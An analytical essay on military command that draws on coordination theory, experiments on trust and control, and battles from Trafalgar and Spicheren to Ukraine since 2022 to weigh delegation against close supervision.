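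Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, thinks it absurd that rational generals would still be waiting after seventeen messages. In several experiments on similar problems, many people chose the equivalent of attacking after only a few. He blames the assumption that the generals have common knowledge of each other's rationality. Without that common knowledge, a general can reason that any sensible person would attack after receiving three messages, and so attack too. The proofs therefore show limits on what an army can guarantee, but they don't predict well what officers will do.

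### Agreeing in advance

The generals' problem is much easier if they meet before going to their hilltops. They can agree to attack at dawn, and then they need only watches to coordinate. Calling off the attack is then the hard part, because a general who sees enemy reinforcements arrive can't be sure that his cancellation got through. Prior agreement lets commanders choose what they will do if no message arrives, and they should choose the action they are less likely to regret.

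They can also agree on a conditional plan, such as "if the bridge is down, everyone uses the ford". This works without a radio if everyone can see the bridge. If only the captain can see it, the rest of the brigade will keep driving towards it until somebody tells them it is down. The best conditions are therefore ones that everyone can observe and knows the others can observe, such as a set time or a flare.

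People are fairly good at recognising such events. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026), participants watched videos of two security guards noticing spilled coffee. When the guards were in plain view of each other, 89.5 percent of participants agreed that the guards could hold beliefs about each other's knowledge nested eighteen levels deep. When both guards were hidden, 17.5 percent still agreed, although neither guard knew that the other had seen the spill. Officers who make this mistake could think they have an agreement when they don't. A commander can reduce the danger by briefing all the captains in one room, where each sees the others receive the same plan.

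People can sometimes coordinate without a plan. *An Electrophysiological Model for Assessing Cognitive Load in Tacit Coordination Games* describes games that reward two people for making the same choice without communicating. People do well at them, apparently because some options stand out. These options are called focal points, or Schelling points, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Two captains who lose contact and must regroup at one of six crossings might both pick the only one with a church. Shared training creates more focal points, which is part of how Boyd's implicit communication could work. If both captains were trained to return to the last rally point, they will probably meet there.

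The philosopher David Lewis made common knowledge part of his definition of a convention. Binmore (2008), in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, questions this requirement, noting that on the standard formal account almost nothing can become common knowledge in a large society. An army has the same difficulty with its doctrine, but its officers can still use a rule if they expect one another to follow it.

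Rules that depend on uncertain information need to be simple. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, two generals meet every weekend somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. Both prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather. One general sees the weather, while the other relies on a forecast that is wrong 1 percent of the time. On a dry day, the first general allows for the chance that the second expects rain, and stands slightly closer to the restaurant. The second general allows for this and adjusts too. Each adjustment shrinks the distance between their dry-day and wet-day positions by 2 percent, until they meet at the same place whatever the weather. If they could stand only at the bar or the restaurant, such a small doubt would not justify moving from one end to the other, and they could keep meeting at the bar on dry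 days and the restaurant on wet ones. For units that must cross a river together, this favours naming a few crossing sites over telling them to use whichever point looks best.

### Two surprises at once

A conditional plan covers only the kinds of event its writers foresaw, and each captain sees only some of what happens. Suppose one captain finds the bridge down and leads his vehicles to the ford in the dark, as agreed. Another captain is guarding the ford from a hill where he can't see the bridge. A prisoner has just told him that enemy armour will try to cross the ford before midnight, so he opens fire when vehicles appear. This can happen even if both captains understood the commander's intent perfectly.

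In an example from the Modern War Institute, a leader sent to take a hill and cover a unit below switches to another hill with better cover. Two leaders who reason this way could arrive on the same hill from opposite sides.

Boundaries can prevent some of these collisions without anyone foreseeing the surprise. If one company must stay west of a track and the other east of it, they will keep apart whatever each finds, but neither can use a better hill on the other side. That restriction may be worth accepting where a mismatch between units would do serious harm.

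### Trafalgar and Jutland

Irion and Callison, in *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare*, describe how Nelson explained his aims to his captains before Trafalgar in 1805 and left them free to engage as they saw fit if they couldn't see his signals. He told them that "no captain can do very wrong" if he places his ship alongside an enemy's. This rule worked well without signals because it needed little coordination. The captains didn't have to pick the same enemy ship or reach the enemy at the same moment. Nelson also made the order of sailing the order of battle, so the fleet didn't have to rearrange itself by signal before fighting.

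The British fleet at Jutland in 1916 relied much more on signals. When Vice-Admiral David Beatty turned his battlecruisers towards the Germans, he ordered the turn by flag. Rear-Admiral Hugh Evan-Thomas, about five miles away with four powerful battleships, didn't turn for several minutes, and the battlecruisers began the fight without his support. The historian Andrew Gordon blames a navy that had come to value obedience to signals over initiative. Beatty also hadn't discussed his methods with Evan-Thomas, who had joined him only days earlier.

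But signals also produced the British fleet's best manoeuvre that day, when Admiral John Jellicoe deployed 24 battleships from columns into a single line across the Germans' path. If each captain had steered for the nearest enemy, the ships might have collided or blocked one another's fire. Jellicoe's manoeuvre needed every ship to turn in the right order, whereas prior understanding suited a close fight between individual ships. The battles also differed in speed, range and visibility, so comparing them is more useful for illustrating the argument than for testing it.

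### Planning for jammed communications

Some officers now want to plan for lost communications from the start. In *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, Galey (2026), a US Air Force major, builds on the service's doctrine of "distributed control". He argues that its planners should delegate specific authorities before an operation and define the conditions under which control passes from one headquarters to another. Higher commanders would keep only a short list of decisions, such as those involving a high risk of escalation, very scarce assets or irreversible strategic consequences. Anyone who wanted to reserve another decision for them would have to justify doing so.

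He also warns against plans that need many conditional approvals or precise timing between forces. Units can follow a clock without messages, but a timed plan runs into trouble when one unit is late and can't tell the others.

Passing control by a rule can recreate the generals' problem. Suppose an air wing takes over after an hour without contact. If the enemy jams only the messages going to the wing, headquarters may keep issuing orders while the wing issues its own. Headquarters could avoid this by giving up control whenever the wing fails to acknowledge a message within half an hour. If headquarters sends a message every ten minutes and both keep accurate time, headquarters will always stop issuing orders before the wing starts. Nobody may be in charge for a while, but two commanders will never direct the same aircraft.

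Galey wants information to circulate widely while decisions stay local. His model is the Royal Air Force in the Battle of Britain, where radar stations and observers supplied a common picture of German raids and local sector stations decided when to launch fighters. That network depended on working links. Galey expects an enemy to attack such links, and relies on commander's intent and shared understanding to keep the force acting together when the links fail. He reports no test of his proposals, and he thinks the Air Force has yet to put much of its own doctrine into practice. Crews who lose contact an hour into a flight will share a picture that is an hour old, and each crew will then update its own copy separately.

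## What trust adds and what checking costs

Headquarters can't watch or correct an air wing that has lost contact, so it has to trust the wing. That means depending on choices that could do harm and that headquarters can't fully check. The models of delegation reduce much of this to divergence, but a commander who says he doesn't trust a captain may be worried about something else.

### Trust down and trust up

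A commander may doubt a captain's competence or his aims. A captain who can't judge the depth of a ford may drown his soldiers while trying to do what his commander wants. Even a skilled captain may care more about sparing his company than about getting the brigade across. Training helps with competence, but it only makes a captain with the wrong aims better at pursuing them.

The captain also needs to trust his commander to forgive an honest mistake. Suppose moving to the ford works 80 percent of the time. The captain counts the credit for a success as 1 and the blame for a failure as L, and he expects neither if he stays at the ruined bridge. On average, he gains from moving only if 0.8 is more than 0.2 × L, so L has to be below 4. If one failure would set his career back further than four successes would advance it, he will stay, even though he is competent and wants what his commander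 wants.

A captain may be sure that his brigade commander would forgive a mistake but that a promotion board would not. Orsini, in The Strategy Bridge, distinguishes unit trust, which leaders and their teams win or lose every day, from institutional trust, which is soldiers' confidence that the army will let them use their initiative. Orsini adds that institutional trust may be the largest influence on trust within a group, but the research cited for this is about citizens' trust in the state, so applying it to a brigade is a guess.

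### Why a selfish captain might keep faith

Many officers keep to the intent out of duty. A repeated game shows when even a purely selfish one would.

Suppose the captain could gain g this month by departing from the intent, perhaps by resting his company somewhere safe when it should be at the river. While his commander trusts him, he enjoys freedom and support worth v a month. If he departs, his commander finds out and never trusts him again. A benefit next month is worth only δ times as much to him as the same benefit now, where δ is between 0 and 1, partly because the two officers may no longer be serving together. Departing therefore loses him δv next month, δ²v the month after, and so on, for a total of δv/(1−δ). He keeps to the intent when g is no more than this total.

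Let v be 1 and g be 8, so departing is worth eight months of being trusted. Suppose the captain discounts the future only because postings end. If the commander has a 1 in 24 chance of leaving each month, his posting lasts 24 months on average and δ is 23/24. The captain would lose 23 by departing and gain only 8, so he does not depart. The table shows what he would lose with shorter postings, and what happens if the captain is as likely to move as the commander.

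| Average posting | Only the commander moves | Both may move |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 23 | 11.3 |
| 12 months | 11 | 5.3 |
| 6 months | 5 | 2.3 |

With 12-month postings for both officers, δ falls to 0.84 and the captain would lose only 5.3, so he takes the 8.

In theory, trust is harder to sustain when a posting has a known end date. In the last month the captain has no future trust to lose, so he departs from the commander's intent. The commander expects this and stops trusting him for that month. Good behaviour in the month before then gains him nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. An army can limit the damage by passing the captain's record to his next commander, which keeps his reputation at stake for the rest of his career.

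The game has another stable outcome, in which the commander never trusts the captain. Then v is zero and the captain has no reason to keep faith, so he confirms the commander's low opinion. Under the formula, trust can be rational, but two officers who start out suspicious may never come to trust each other.

The example so far assumes that the commander always notices a departure. If he notices only with probability p, the captain's expected loss is p times the full loss. With 24-month postings for the commander alone, p has to be at least 8/23, or about 35 percent, to deter the captain. With 12-month postings, it has to be at least about 73 percent. If the commander never checks, the captain risks nothing, and the commander has no reason in this model to trust him.

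Suppose the commander notices everything but can't tell an honest mistake from a departure, and withdraws his trust after either. A faithful captain with a 10 percent chance of an honest mistake each month will probably lose that trust within the year. In the formula, 0.9δ replaces δ, and the 23 falls to about 6.3, so the captain now gains more by departing than by staying faithful. To keep him faithful, the commander has to forgive honest mistakes, which requires checks good enough to tell them from departures.

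### The minimum transfer

The game leaves out resentment. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested whether control reduces the effort that people would otherwise give freely. Participants played either an agent, who started with 120 points, or a principal, who started with none. Each point the agent transferred gave the principal two. Before the transfer, the principal could impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group, or leave the agent free to choose any amount. Agents stated what they would transfer in each case.

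| Minimum available | Average transfer when free | Average transfer under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

On average, a principal who imposed the minimum of 5 received about 24 points, but would have received 50 by trusting the agent. Any minimum should help the principal if the agent is selfish, because a selfish agent would transfer nothing if free. Most agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

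The highest minimum did much less harm because it forced selfish agents to give more. An enforceable minimum of 30 would have guaranteed the principal more than trust produced in any of the groups. This supports firm control where a superior can specify what he wants. A brigade commander can require the captain to reach the river by ten o'clock, but he can't set a minimum for how carefully the captain looks for mud.

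Later researchers mostly found a weaker effect. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the experiment's low and medium minimum requirements three times with 364 students. Their results largely conflicted with the original, and the hidden costs were mostly small. By 2012 the same researchers had four repetitions, which they wrote largely confirmed that hidden costs exist. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. The effect is probably real, but these results give a commander little reason to expect that a small requirement will halve anyone's effort.

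The effect of control also depends on who imposes it and how. *Control aversion in hierarchies* (De Chiara, Engl and colleagues, 2025) found in a laboratory experiment that people react more strongly against control by their direct superior than by someone further up. This suggests that the captain would resent a reporting requirement more if it came from his battalion commander than from division. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* found hidden costs even when principal and agent stood to earn money from the same outcome, so a shared interest doesn't remove them. The costs were smaller when a restriction applied to all agents as a rule than when it applied to one individual. "Every company reports at midnight" should therefore cause less offence than "you report at midnight". But principals were less willing to restrict agents when they had to do it through a general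 rule.

### Two checklists in a bakery

Students allocating points in a laboratory are in a very different situation from soldiers, or even from employees with a regular boss. *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2024) tested less monitoring in a German bakery chain with 145 stores. Staff had to record when bread left the oven and whether they had smiled at customers. After surveying workers and managers, the researchers picked two checklists that seemed to take a lot of time for little benefit, and the firm dropped them in a random half of the stores.

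Sales rose by 2.7 percent in those stores, and fewer store managers quit. Food waste and theft didn't measurably increase, and undercover shoppers didn't give lower scores. The sales gain was similar in busy and quiet hours, so it doesn't seem to have come from the time saved. Workers' trust and commitment improved, but unskilled workers became more likely to leave, perhaps because the lists had given them some structure.

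Before the trial, regional managers had predicted store by store where dropping the lists would work. Sales rose by 5 percent in the stores they picked, about half of the total, and there was no effect in the others. This is good evidence that the right degree of control depends on the situation, and it suggests that a superior who knows the units can often tell how much control each one needs. A battalion commander may know which of his captains to leave alone, even if nobody could write the criteria into a manual. However, the overall estimates are somewhat noisy, and the stakes were far lower than in war, since the worst likely mistake was wasted bread.

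Afterwards the firm abolished one of the lists everywhere but brought back the other, which helped staff coordinate production. Friebel and his co-authors explain such choices with a calculation. A check is worth having if the chance of a problem, times the chance that the check catches it, times the harm the problem would do, exceeds the time the check takes plus the harm it does to motivation. Suppose a position report takes a platoon two minutes and causes resentment as harmful as losing another three. If one platoon in twenty is in the wrong place and the report catches half of those errors, the report is worthwhile when an uncorrected error does more harm than losing 200 minutes. An error on a quiet approach march may not do that much harm, but one near a minefield, or when the platoon is due on a bridge that forty other units need, almost certainly does.

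Friebel and colleagues also cite five randomised field trials in which monitoring helped. In one, the number of suspected bad calls at a company's call centres fell when the company announced that it would check more calls. Some workers didn't react, apparently because they believed in doing the job properly anyway.

### Trust and team performance

Advocates of mission command usually claim that trust makes a force both more effective and more pleasant to serve in. In *Trust and team performance*, De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie (2016) pooled 112 studies covering 7,763 teams and found a correlation of 0.30 between trust among team members and team performance. As a rough guide, a team with above-average trust would have about a 60 percent chance of above-average performance, compared with about 40 percent for a team with below-average trust.

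Morrissette's *Team trust and team performance* found a similar average of 0.34 across 84 studies of 5,582 teams. But the results varied much more than chance would explain, and a standard calculation from her figures attributes almost four-fifths of the variation to real differences between the studies. In a related 2020 paper, *Trust and performance in business teams*, Morrissette complains that earlier meta-analyses treated whole organisations as teams and counted satisfaction and innovativeness as performance.

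Good performance could easily lead to trust rather than result from it, because people come to trust teammates they have succeeded with. De Jong and his co-authors found that the correlation held after they allowed for past performance and for trust in the team's leader, which rules out the simplest version of this objection. Good training could still raise both trust and performance. The bakery trial removed checklists from randomly chosen stores, so the change did cause the higher sales. Trust rose as well, but the trial can't show that sales rose because of it.

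The evidence on teams does not clearly favour decentralised command either. According to ScienceForWork's *Trust*, a summary of the same meta-analysis, trust matters most where a small group makes the decisions and least where people can work fairly independently. This fits the river crossing, where a company that headquarters orders onto a pontoon bridge at 3:40 depends heavily on whoever wrote the timetable. Commanders who prefer detailed orders also need trust, mainly from their subordinates.

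### Watching from headquarters

Live video and data make it much easier for commanders to check on their units, and so to interfere. The commanders stacked in helicopters over Vietnam had to fly there to do so. Orsini argues that in Iraq and Afghanistan the U.S. Army dispersed its units but centralised command in practice, in pursuit of near-perfect information. Major Salvatore Corrado describes how this happens in a 2025 thesis summarised in a U.S. Army list. When a unit departs slightly from what its superiors expect, the senior leaders watching the data feel compelled to step in, and subordinates become less used to deciding for themselves. Captain Esther Yoon, in a 2021 paper on the same list, adds that linking everything to one operations centre spreads responsibility across a large staff and makes its members afraid of risk.

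Officers make these arguments without measurements to support them. Orsini also notes that the Army centralised training decisions in the 1990s and again in the 2010s, when its budgets were tight, so the cameras are not to blame for everything.

Still, some of the temptation comes simply from looking more often. Suppose that each time a commander checks on a company that is doing well, there is a 5 percent chance that something looks wrong, such as vehicles standing still. Over four hourly reports, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19 percent. If he instead glances at a video feed every five minutes for those four hours, he looks 48 times and the chance rises to 91 percent. The real difference would be smaller because the glances are not independent (parked vehicles may stay parked), but even a patient commander with a feed will see more apparent mistakes than an impatient one who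 waits for reports.

The best measurements of electronic monitoring come from civilian work. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) pooled 94 samples and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance on average. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, reported that workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was open and less invasive. Most of these workers had employers who wanted to know how hard they were working. A headquarters may need a video feed for another reason, such as to avoid shelling its own soldiers, and an average across call centres and offices is then little help in judging whether the feed is worthwhile.

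Surveys could show whether soldiers think their army practises the mission command it advocates. Orsini believes that the U.S. Army doesn't, but he gives no survey figures. He does point out a problem with such surveys. Everyone cheers when a chief of staff calls for less micromanagement, but tasks keep arriving in the old detailed form, so a soldier who is asked whether the Army values initiative may be rating the speech rather than the practice. It would be more useful to ask a captain about the last time he departed from a plan, what his commander did about it, and whether he would do it again. Researchers should put the same questions to the commander separately, because the two may remember it differently.

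### The directed telescope

A commander can check on subordinates without watching all of them all the time. Van Creveld, in his history of command in war, used the phrase "directed telescope" for a means of looking closely at any part of the battlefield or of one's own army when the regular reports aren't enough. For this, Napoleon sent trusted officers to look at a particular corps, road or fortress and report straight back to him. Listening to his subordinates' radio networks served much the same purpose for Gavish in 1967.

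Regular reports pass through several headquarters, and each may summarise them or soften bad news. A commander who relies only on these reports and distrusts them will tend to demand more from everybody. Sending someone to look at the one thing that worries him can support delegation, because he can then leave the other companies alone.

Occasional visits may also be enough to keep subordinates honest. In the repeated game with 24-month postings, the commander had to notice about 35 percent of departures. If a brigade has twelve companies and a visit reveals anything wrong that month, unannounced visits to five companies each month would be enough. The visiting officer can also ask the captain why his vehicles are standing still, which a drone can't. The captain's answer helps the commander tell an honest mistake from a departure and decide what to forgive.

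The method can go wrong if subordinates regard the visitors as spies, or if the visitors start giving orders, which would leave a captain with two superiors, one of whom knows little about his plan. Ravid's findings suggest telling the companies that visits will happen, but not when.

### What nobody sees

Without any checks, a commander also can't learn whom to trust. Suppose half of all captains always keep to the intent, and each of the others has a 50 percent chance of departing from it in any given month. A new brigade commander who checks a captain for three months and finds nothing wrong can be 89 percent sure that the captain is faithful. After five clean months, he can be 97 percent sure. If he doesn't check, he stays at 50 percent however long they serve together, and a good captain can't earn more freedom.

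The worst consequences of unchecked trust fall on people outside the army. In 2020 Australia's official Brereton inquiry reported credible information that members of the country's special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. Small patrols operated far from headquarters under experienced patrol commanders, whom their officers admired and rarely questioned. The inquiry found no evidence that commanders above patrol level knew about the killings. More written reports would probably not have revealed them, because soldiers routinely embellished the reports and sometimes invented their contents. Afghan villagers complained, but officers tended to dismiss the complaints as Taliban propaganda or attempts to get compensation.

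## Evidence from wars

The Brereton inquiry took four years and heard more than 400 witnesses to establish what a few small patrols had done. Historians of command usually have thinner records, and it is harder to establish whether an army won or lost because of how its commanders gave orders.

### What a battle can show

Winners tend to differ from losers in several ways at once. The Prussian army that gave its officers latitude in 1870 also had better artillery and more men in the field than the French. If decentralised command raised an army's chance of winning an otherwise even battle from 50 to 60 percent, a large advantage, a researcher would still need the results of nearly 200 such battles to have a good chance of detecting it. History doesn't contain 200 even battles between armies that differed only in how they were commanded.

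Writers also choose their cases after they know the result. Suppose officers disobey orders in 100 battles and it works half the time. If manuals and memoirs preserve all 50 successes but only ten of the failures, a reader will think that disobedience works five times out of six. People also tend to call a departure from orders "initiative" if it succeeded and "insubordination" if it failed.

An army's manuals are a poor guide to what its officers did. German doctrine in the Second World War explicitly included mission command, but Anthony King, a British professor of war studies, argues in Task & Purpose's *4 Myths Of Mission Command Everyone Should Reconsider* that Erwin Rommel was not the model of it that admirers often describe. While leading the 7th Panzer Division through France in 1940, Rommel ignored his own superior's intentions, and he took over from his regimental commanders at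 moments of crisis on the Meuse and at Arras. A historian who classified the division by its doctrine would credit mission command with victories that Rommel won partly by detailed command.

One well-documented battle can refute the claim that a command style always works. It can also show how a style helped or did harm, if the records include the wording of the order, what the subordinate knew and the effects of his choice.

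### Spicheren, 1870

In August 1870 Moltke wanted to bring several armies together against the French near the river Saar, so that one could hold them in front while another struck their flank. Karl von Steinmetz, commander of the Prussian First Army, moved south onto roads that Moltke had assigned to the Second Army. On 6 August one of his divisions attacked the heights at Spicheren, believing that only a rearguard held them, but a whole French corps was there.

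Moltke had not ordered a battle that day, but neighbouring Prussian commanders heard the guns and marched towards them without waiting for instructions. By evening the French were retreating. Several French divisions had also been within a few hours' march. One set off to help, stopped when the firing seemed to die down, and went back to its camp.

Commanders acting on their own initiative therefore started a battle that Moltke didn't want, and then won it. Both sides could hear the same guns, so the contrast with the French divisions is good evidence for a habit of helping without orders. But the Prussians and their allies lost nearly 5,000 men to the French army's 4,000, and the French corps escaped the larger trap that Moltke had been preparing. Twelve days later, at Gravelotte, Steinmetz sent his troops across a ravine against strong French positions, with heavy losses and little result.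 The king removed him in September. Prussia had enough men and guns to absorb Steinmetz's mistakes, but a weaker army might have lost the campaign because of them.

### Two German generals in 1914

On 17 August 1914, Hermann von François, a corps commander in East Prussia, attacked the Russians at Stallupönen although his army commander wanted to fight further back. When ordered to break off, he replied that he would do so once he had beaten the Russians. He took about 3,000 prisoners, but their advance continued.

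Later that month he disobeyed again, under new commanders. Erich Ludendorff, the army's chief of staff, ordered a full attack, but François held back because much of his artillery had not arrived. After his attack eventually succeeded, Ludendorff told him to turn north-east and help a neighbouring corps. François instead pushed east and stretched a thin line of troops across the Russian Second Army's escape route. The Germans took about 92,000 prisoners in what became known as the Battle of Tannenberg.

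François judged the situation better than Ludendorff did, and it's hard to see how detailed command would have produced the same result. He was also lucky. The Germans had intercepted uncoded Russian radio orders, so they knew that a second Russian army was not hurrying to help. If the encircled troops had broken through his thin line, textbooks would probably cite François, like Steinmetz, as an example of harmful disobedience.

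In France, Alexander von Kluck commanded the German First Army, on the wing nearest Paris. Moltke's nephew, also called Helmuth von Moltke, was now chief of the general staff. On the night of 2 September he ordered the armies to drive the French south-east, away from Paris. Kluck was to follow the Second Army and guard its flank.

Kluck was about a day's march ahead of the Second Army. He thought the French would get away if he waited for it to pass, so he crossed the Marne and left one weak corps facing Paris. On 5 September its commander, Hans von Gronau, attacked on his own initiative to find out what was in front of him. He discovered a new French army a day before it planned to attack. Kluck then pulled his troops back to fight it, which opened a gap of about 40 kilometres between him and the Second Army. British and French troops marched into the gap, and on 9 September the Germans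 began to retreat.

Moltke's directive contained a purpose and a limit, and Kluck believed that he could achieve the purpose only by breaking the limit. Under modern doctrine, this would not count as disciplined initiative, which has to respect both. But a commander who writes such an order needs to say whether the purpose or the limit matters more if they conflict.

Moltke also exercised very little control. He was in Luxembourg, more than 200 kilometres away, and radio messages could take most of a day to get through, so more detailed orders would have reached Kluck too late to be useful. Moltke sent a lieutenant colonel, Richard Hentsch, round the armies by car with spoken instructions, to observe and report back. Hentsch ended up acting as a commander himself when he told Kluck's chief of staff that the army must retreat. Historians still argue about whether he had the authority to do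 so.

### Sinai, 1956

Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff in 1956, described his orders as little more than a destination and a deadline. He might give a commander an axis of advance and 48 hours to reach the Suez Canal. The commander was to keep reporting his progress but not ask for more men or vehicles, because there were none.

Dayan's plan did set one important limit by keeping the 7th Armoured Brigade out of the fighting until 31 October, two days after paratroopers landed deep in Sinai. Britain and France had secretly agreed with Israel to attack Egypt too, and Dayan wanted the first moves to look like a raid until they joined in. Assaf Simhoni, the head of Israel's Southern Command, would not rely on other countries' promises and sent the brigade in a day early. Dayan was furious, but he let it continue. The brigade found a way round the main Egyptian defences and captured the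 road junction at Abu Ageila from behind.

Simhoni's decision resembles the captain's move to a ford beside a village under truce, because in both cases the higher commander had a diplomatic reason for a restriction that made little tactical sense. Simhoni got away with it, partly because the British and French did attack.

Headquarters allowed Ariel Sharon, who commanded the paratroopers, to send a patrol into the Mitla Pass. He sent a much larger force, which drove into an ambush. The Israelis lost 38 men taking the pass, and the brigade then left it. Dayan objected more to the misleading word "patrol" than to the attack itself. He thought it worse for a unit to do less than its duty than to do more.

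In the same campaign, one Israeli brigade watched two others fight for an objective. Near Abu Ageila, tanks from one brigade fired on those of another and knocked several out. Dayan later wrote that, with so much improvisation and no strong controlling hand, "our capacity for misadventure" had been limitless. His brigade commanders agreed about the aim and were eager to fight, but they needed to know what the other brigades were doing, and sharing his intent more fully would not have solved that problem.

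Israel took nearly all of Sinai in about a week in 1956, but the victory is weak evidence of how well Dayan's orders worked, because Egypt began withdrawing its army once British and French aircraft started bombing. The campaign's mistakes are better evidence because their causes are easier to trace. In 1967 Israeli generals still gave broad orders, but Gavish, the head of Southern Command, was listening to the radio networks.

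### The helicopters over Vietnam

Van Creveld's picture of a company commander in Vietnam, with three levels of superiors circling above him, is probably the best-known illustration of overcontrol. Van Creveld writes that each superior wanted the men on the ground to tune to his frequency and explain the situation, which interfered with the fighting. If four commanders each ask for a two-minute account every ten minutes, the captain spends eight of those minutes talking to them.

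The passage describes a pattern but gives no specific company, order or result, so it can't show how often the interference made things worse. A battalion commander in a helicopter could also direct artillery fire, warn of enemy movement and have the wounded evacuated. Pigeau and McCann quote the passage only to show how technology can encourage too much control.

Commanders in helicopters could not always see the fighting below. In November 1965, North Vietnamese troops attacked an American battalion strung out along a trail near a clearing called Landing Zone Albany. The battalion commander had just called his company commanders to the front of the column, so most of them were away from their soldiers when the shooting began. The brigade commander flew overhead, but trees and tall grass hid the fighting. He needed reports from the ground to form a clear picture, and the battalion commander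 could tell him little. In the battle, 155 Americans died.

Short command tours, as well as technology, encouraged close supervision. American officers typically commanded a battalion for about six months, which left little time for trust to grow and gave each officer one short chance to impress a promotion board.

### Ukraine and Russia since 2022

Many observers explained Ukraine's early successes against the Russian invasion by command style. In this account, Ukrainian junior officers acted on their own judgement while the Russians waited for orders. There is evidence for the Russian half. Many Russian units learned only a day or so in advance, or less, that they would be invading. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi and three co-authors, quoted in RUSI's *The Russians’ kill-chain is improving*, found in 2022 that Russian leaders were culturally averse to giving subordinates the context they needed to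 exercise judgement. (RUSI is a British defence research institute.)

The same researchers gave much of the credit for saving Kyiv to massed fire from two Ukrainian artillery brigades, and artillery on that scale needs central direction. They judged the more famous small teams with anti-tank missiles to be less decisive.

Russian forces have also learned faster than one would expect of a rigid army. After Ukrainian rockets destroyed many of their headquarters in July 2022, they moved major ones out of range, put them in hardened structures and connected them by cable. An analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2023) found evidence of a centralised process for identifying shortcomings in how the army used its equipment. An army that gives a captain little freedom can still spread a good idea quickly by ordering everyone to adopt it. But Russian units from the battalion down still relied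 largely on unencrypted analogue radios, partly because they lacked trained signallers.

#### Orders to retake lost ground

The evidence that Ukraine's army commands through shared intent and trust is weaker. In early 2025, nine Ukrainian commanders described their army's command culture for the Kyiv Independent's *As Ukraine’s fate hangs in the balance*, and several called it Soviet. One, a company commander known as Veter, had been ordered to send four soldiers to reinforce a position that four National Guardsmen supposedly held. His men found only two, one too badly wounded to walk. The guardsmen's commander was in radio contact with the position but claimed not to have known this. Russian artillery destroyed the position several days later, and all the soldiers there went missing, including Veter's brother.

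Commanders lied about lost positions partly because they feared the consequences of reporting them. Ruslan Mykula, who co-founded a project that maps the front, said that officers who reported a lost position expected an order to retake it, whether or not they had the troops. Bohdan Krotevych, a former chief of staff of the Azov Brigade, recalled a senior officer asking him to delay reporting a destroyed position. The officer's sector had already reported 25 lost positions, compared with 20 in the neighbouring one.

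False reports also endangered neighbouring units. In April 2024 Russian troops broke through at Ocheretyne after a unit next to Ukraine's 47th Brigade withdrew without telling the brigade's soldiers. A battalion commander in the 47th said the neighbours had kept saying that everything was fine. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that subordinates will withhold information in this way when they expect their superiors to overrule them. Headquarters then issues detailed orders based on positions its troops do not hold.

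The accounts of nine people, some anonymous and some in open conflict with their superiors, can't establish how common false reporting was in Ukraine's army. Ukraine's General Staff denied punishing commanders simply for losing positions and said it investigates those who conceal losses. But the accounts come from different brigades and describe the same incentive, which makes them hard to dismiss. The Russian army had a similar problem. In November 2025 Russia's chief of the general staff told President Putin that Russian forces had taken the city of Kupiansk, and three weeks later the Ukrainian president filmed himself at its entrance.

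Some Ukrainian officers protected their units by refusing impossible orders. Krotevych said that Azov's leaders did not pass such orders down to their battalions, and instead explained to higher command why the mission couldn't be done. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, said that a Western brigade commander should also object and propose an alternative, but would have to do his best to obey if his superior insisted because of larger considerations.

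#### What drones changed

A Ukrainian or Russian brigade commander can now watch a platoon live on video. Roger McDermott, a specialist on the Russian military, warns in Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem* that this creates an illusion of control. A symbol on a screen shows where a company is, but it may not show whether the company's leader has slept in the past two days.

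McDermott compares this with the case of Aleksandr Svechin, who commanded a Russian regiment in 1915. An order to stay forward reached Svechin hours after he had begun to withdraw, and his division then reprimanded him for not carrying it out. When he confronted the division commander, he learned that the commander approved of the withdrawal. The headquarters had written the reprimand largely to protect itself in a dispute with another formation, a motive it would still have had if video had removed the delay.

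*Drone Warfare And Officer Training* concludes instead that drones have shifted authority to lower tactical levels. Both claims can be true. A platoon with its own drones can find and attack a target that it once had to report to the artillery, while a brigade commander watches. How much the platoon decides for itself then depends on how often its superiors intervene, which neither source measures. *One Army, Two Generals*, from the newsletter easternbrief, relays an anonymous claim that Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, wanted to control even the location of a trench, but this is second-hand evidence about one commander.

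#### Too much control and too little coordination

In *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine’s Offensive Operations, 2022–23*, Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024) attribute the failure of Ukraine's summer 2023 offensive to causes other than command style. The plan called for twelve brigades to break through along 30 kilometres of front and isolate the town of Tokmak within seven days, before more than six Russian regiments could fight back. But Ukraine's partners spent four months deciding what to send, so the brigades had too little time to train on the equipment. Most experienced troops stayed in the existing front line, and commanders divided their resources among several directions of attack. Russia knew where the attack would come, and when the first assaults failed, it could use all 105,000 troops it had in the sector.

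Giving captains more freedom would not have delivered the missing equipment. But some of these problems were failures of command, especially the planners' hope that Russian soldiers would panic as they had near Kharkiv in 2022. Watling and colleagues worked with the Ukrainian General Staff, avoided assigning blame and said that their analysis was not impartial, so they may have understated the faults of senior officers.

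Ukraine's brigades were also poorly coordinated. Forces News describes an army of dozens of semi-autonomous brigades under temporary groupings, which caused problems with communications, logistics and the chain of command. According to Frag Out! Magazine, brigade headquarters also had to direct a mix of borrowed battalions. Most armies would put several brigades under a corps, a permanent headquarters with its own artillery and engineers. According to Militarnyi's *On the Organisation of Command and Control*, when Ukrainian officers tried to bring corps back in 2022, one government official dismissed the idea as "a Soviet relic".

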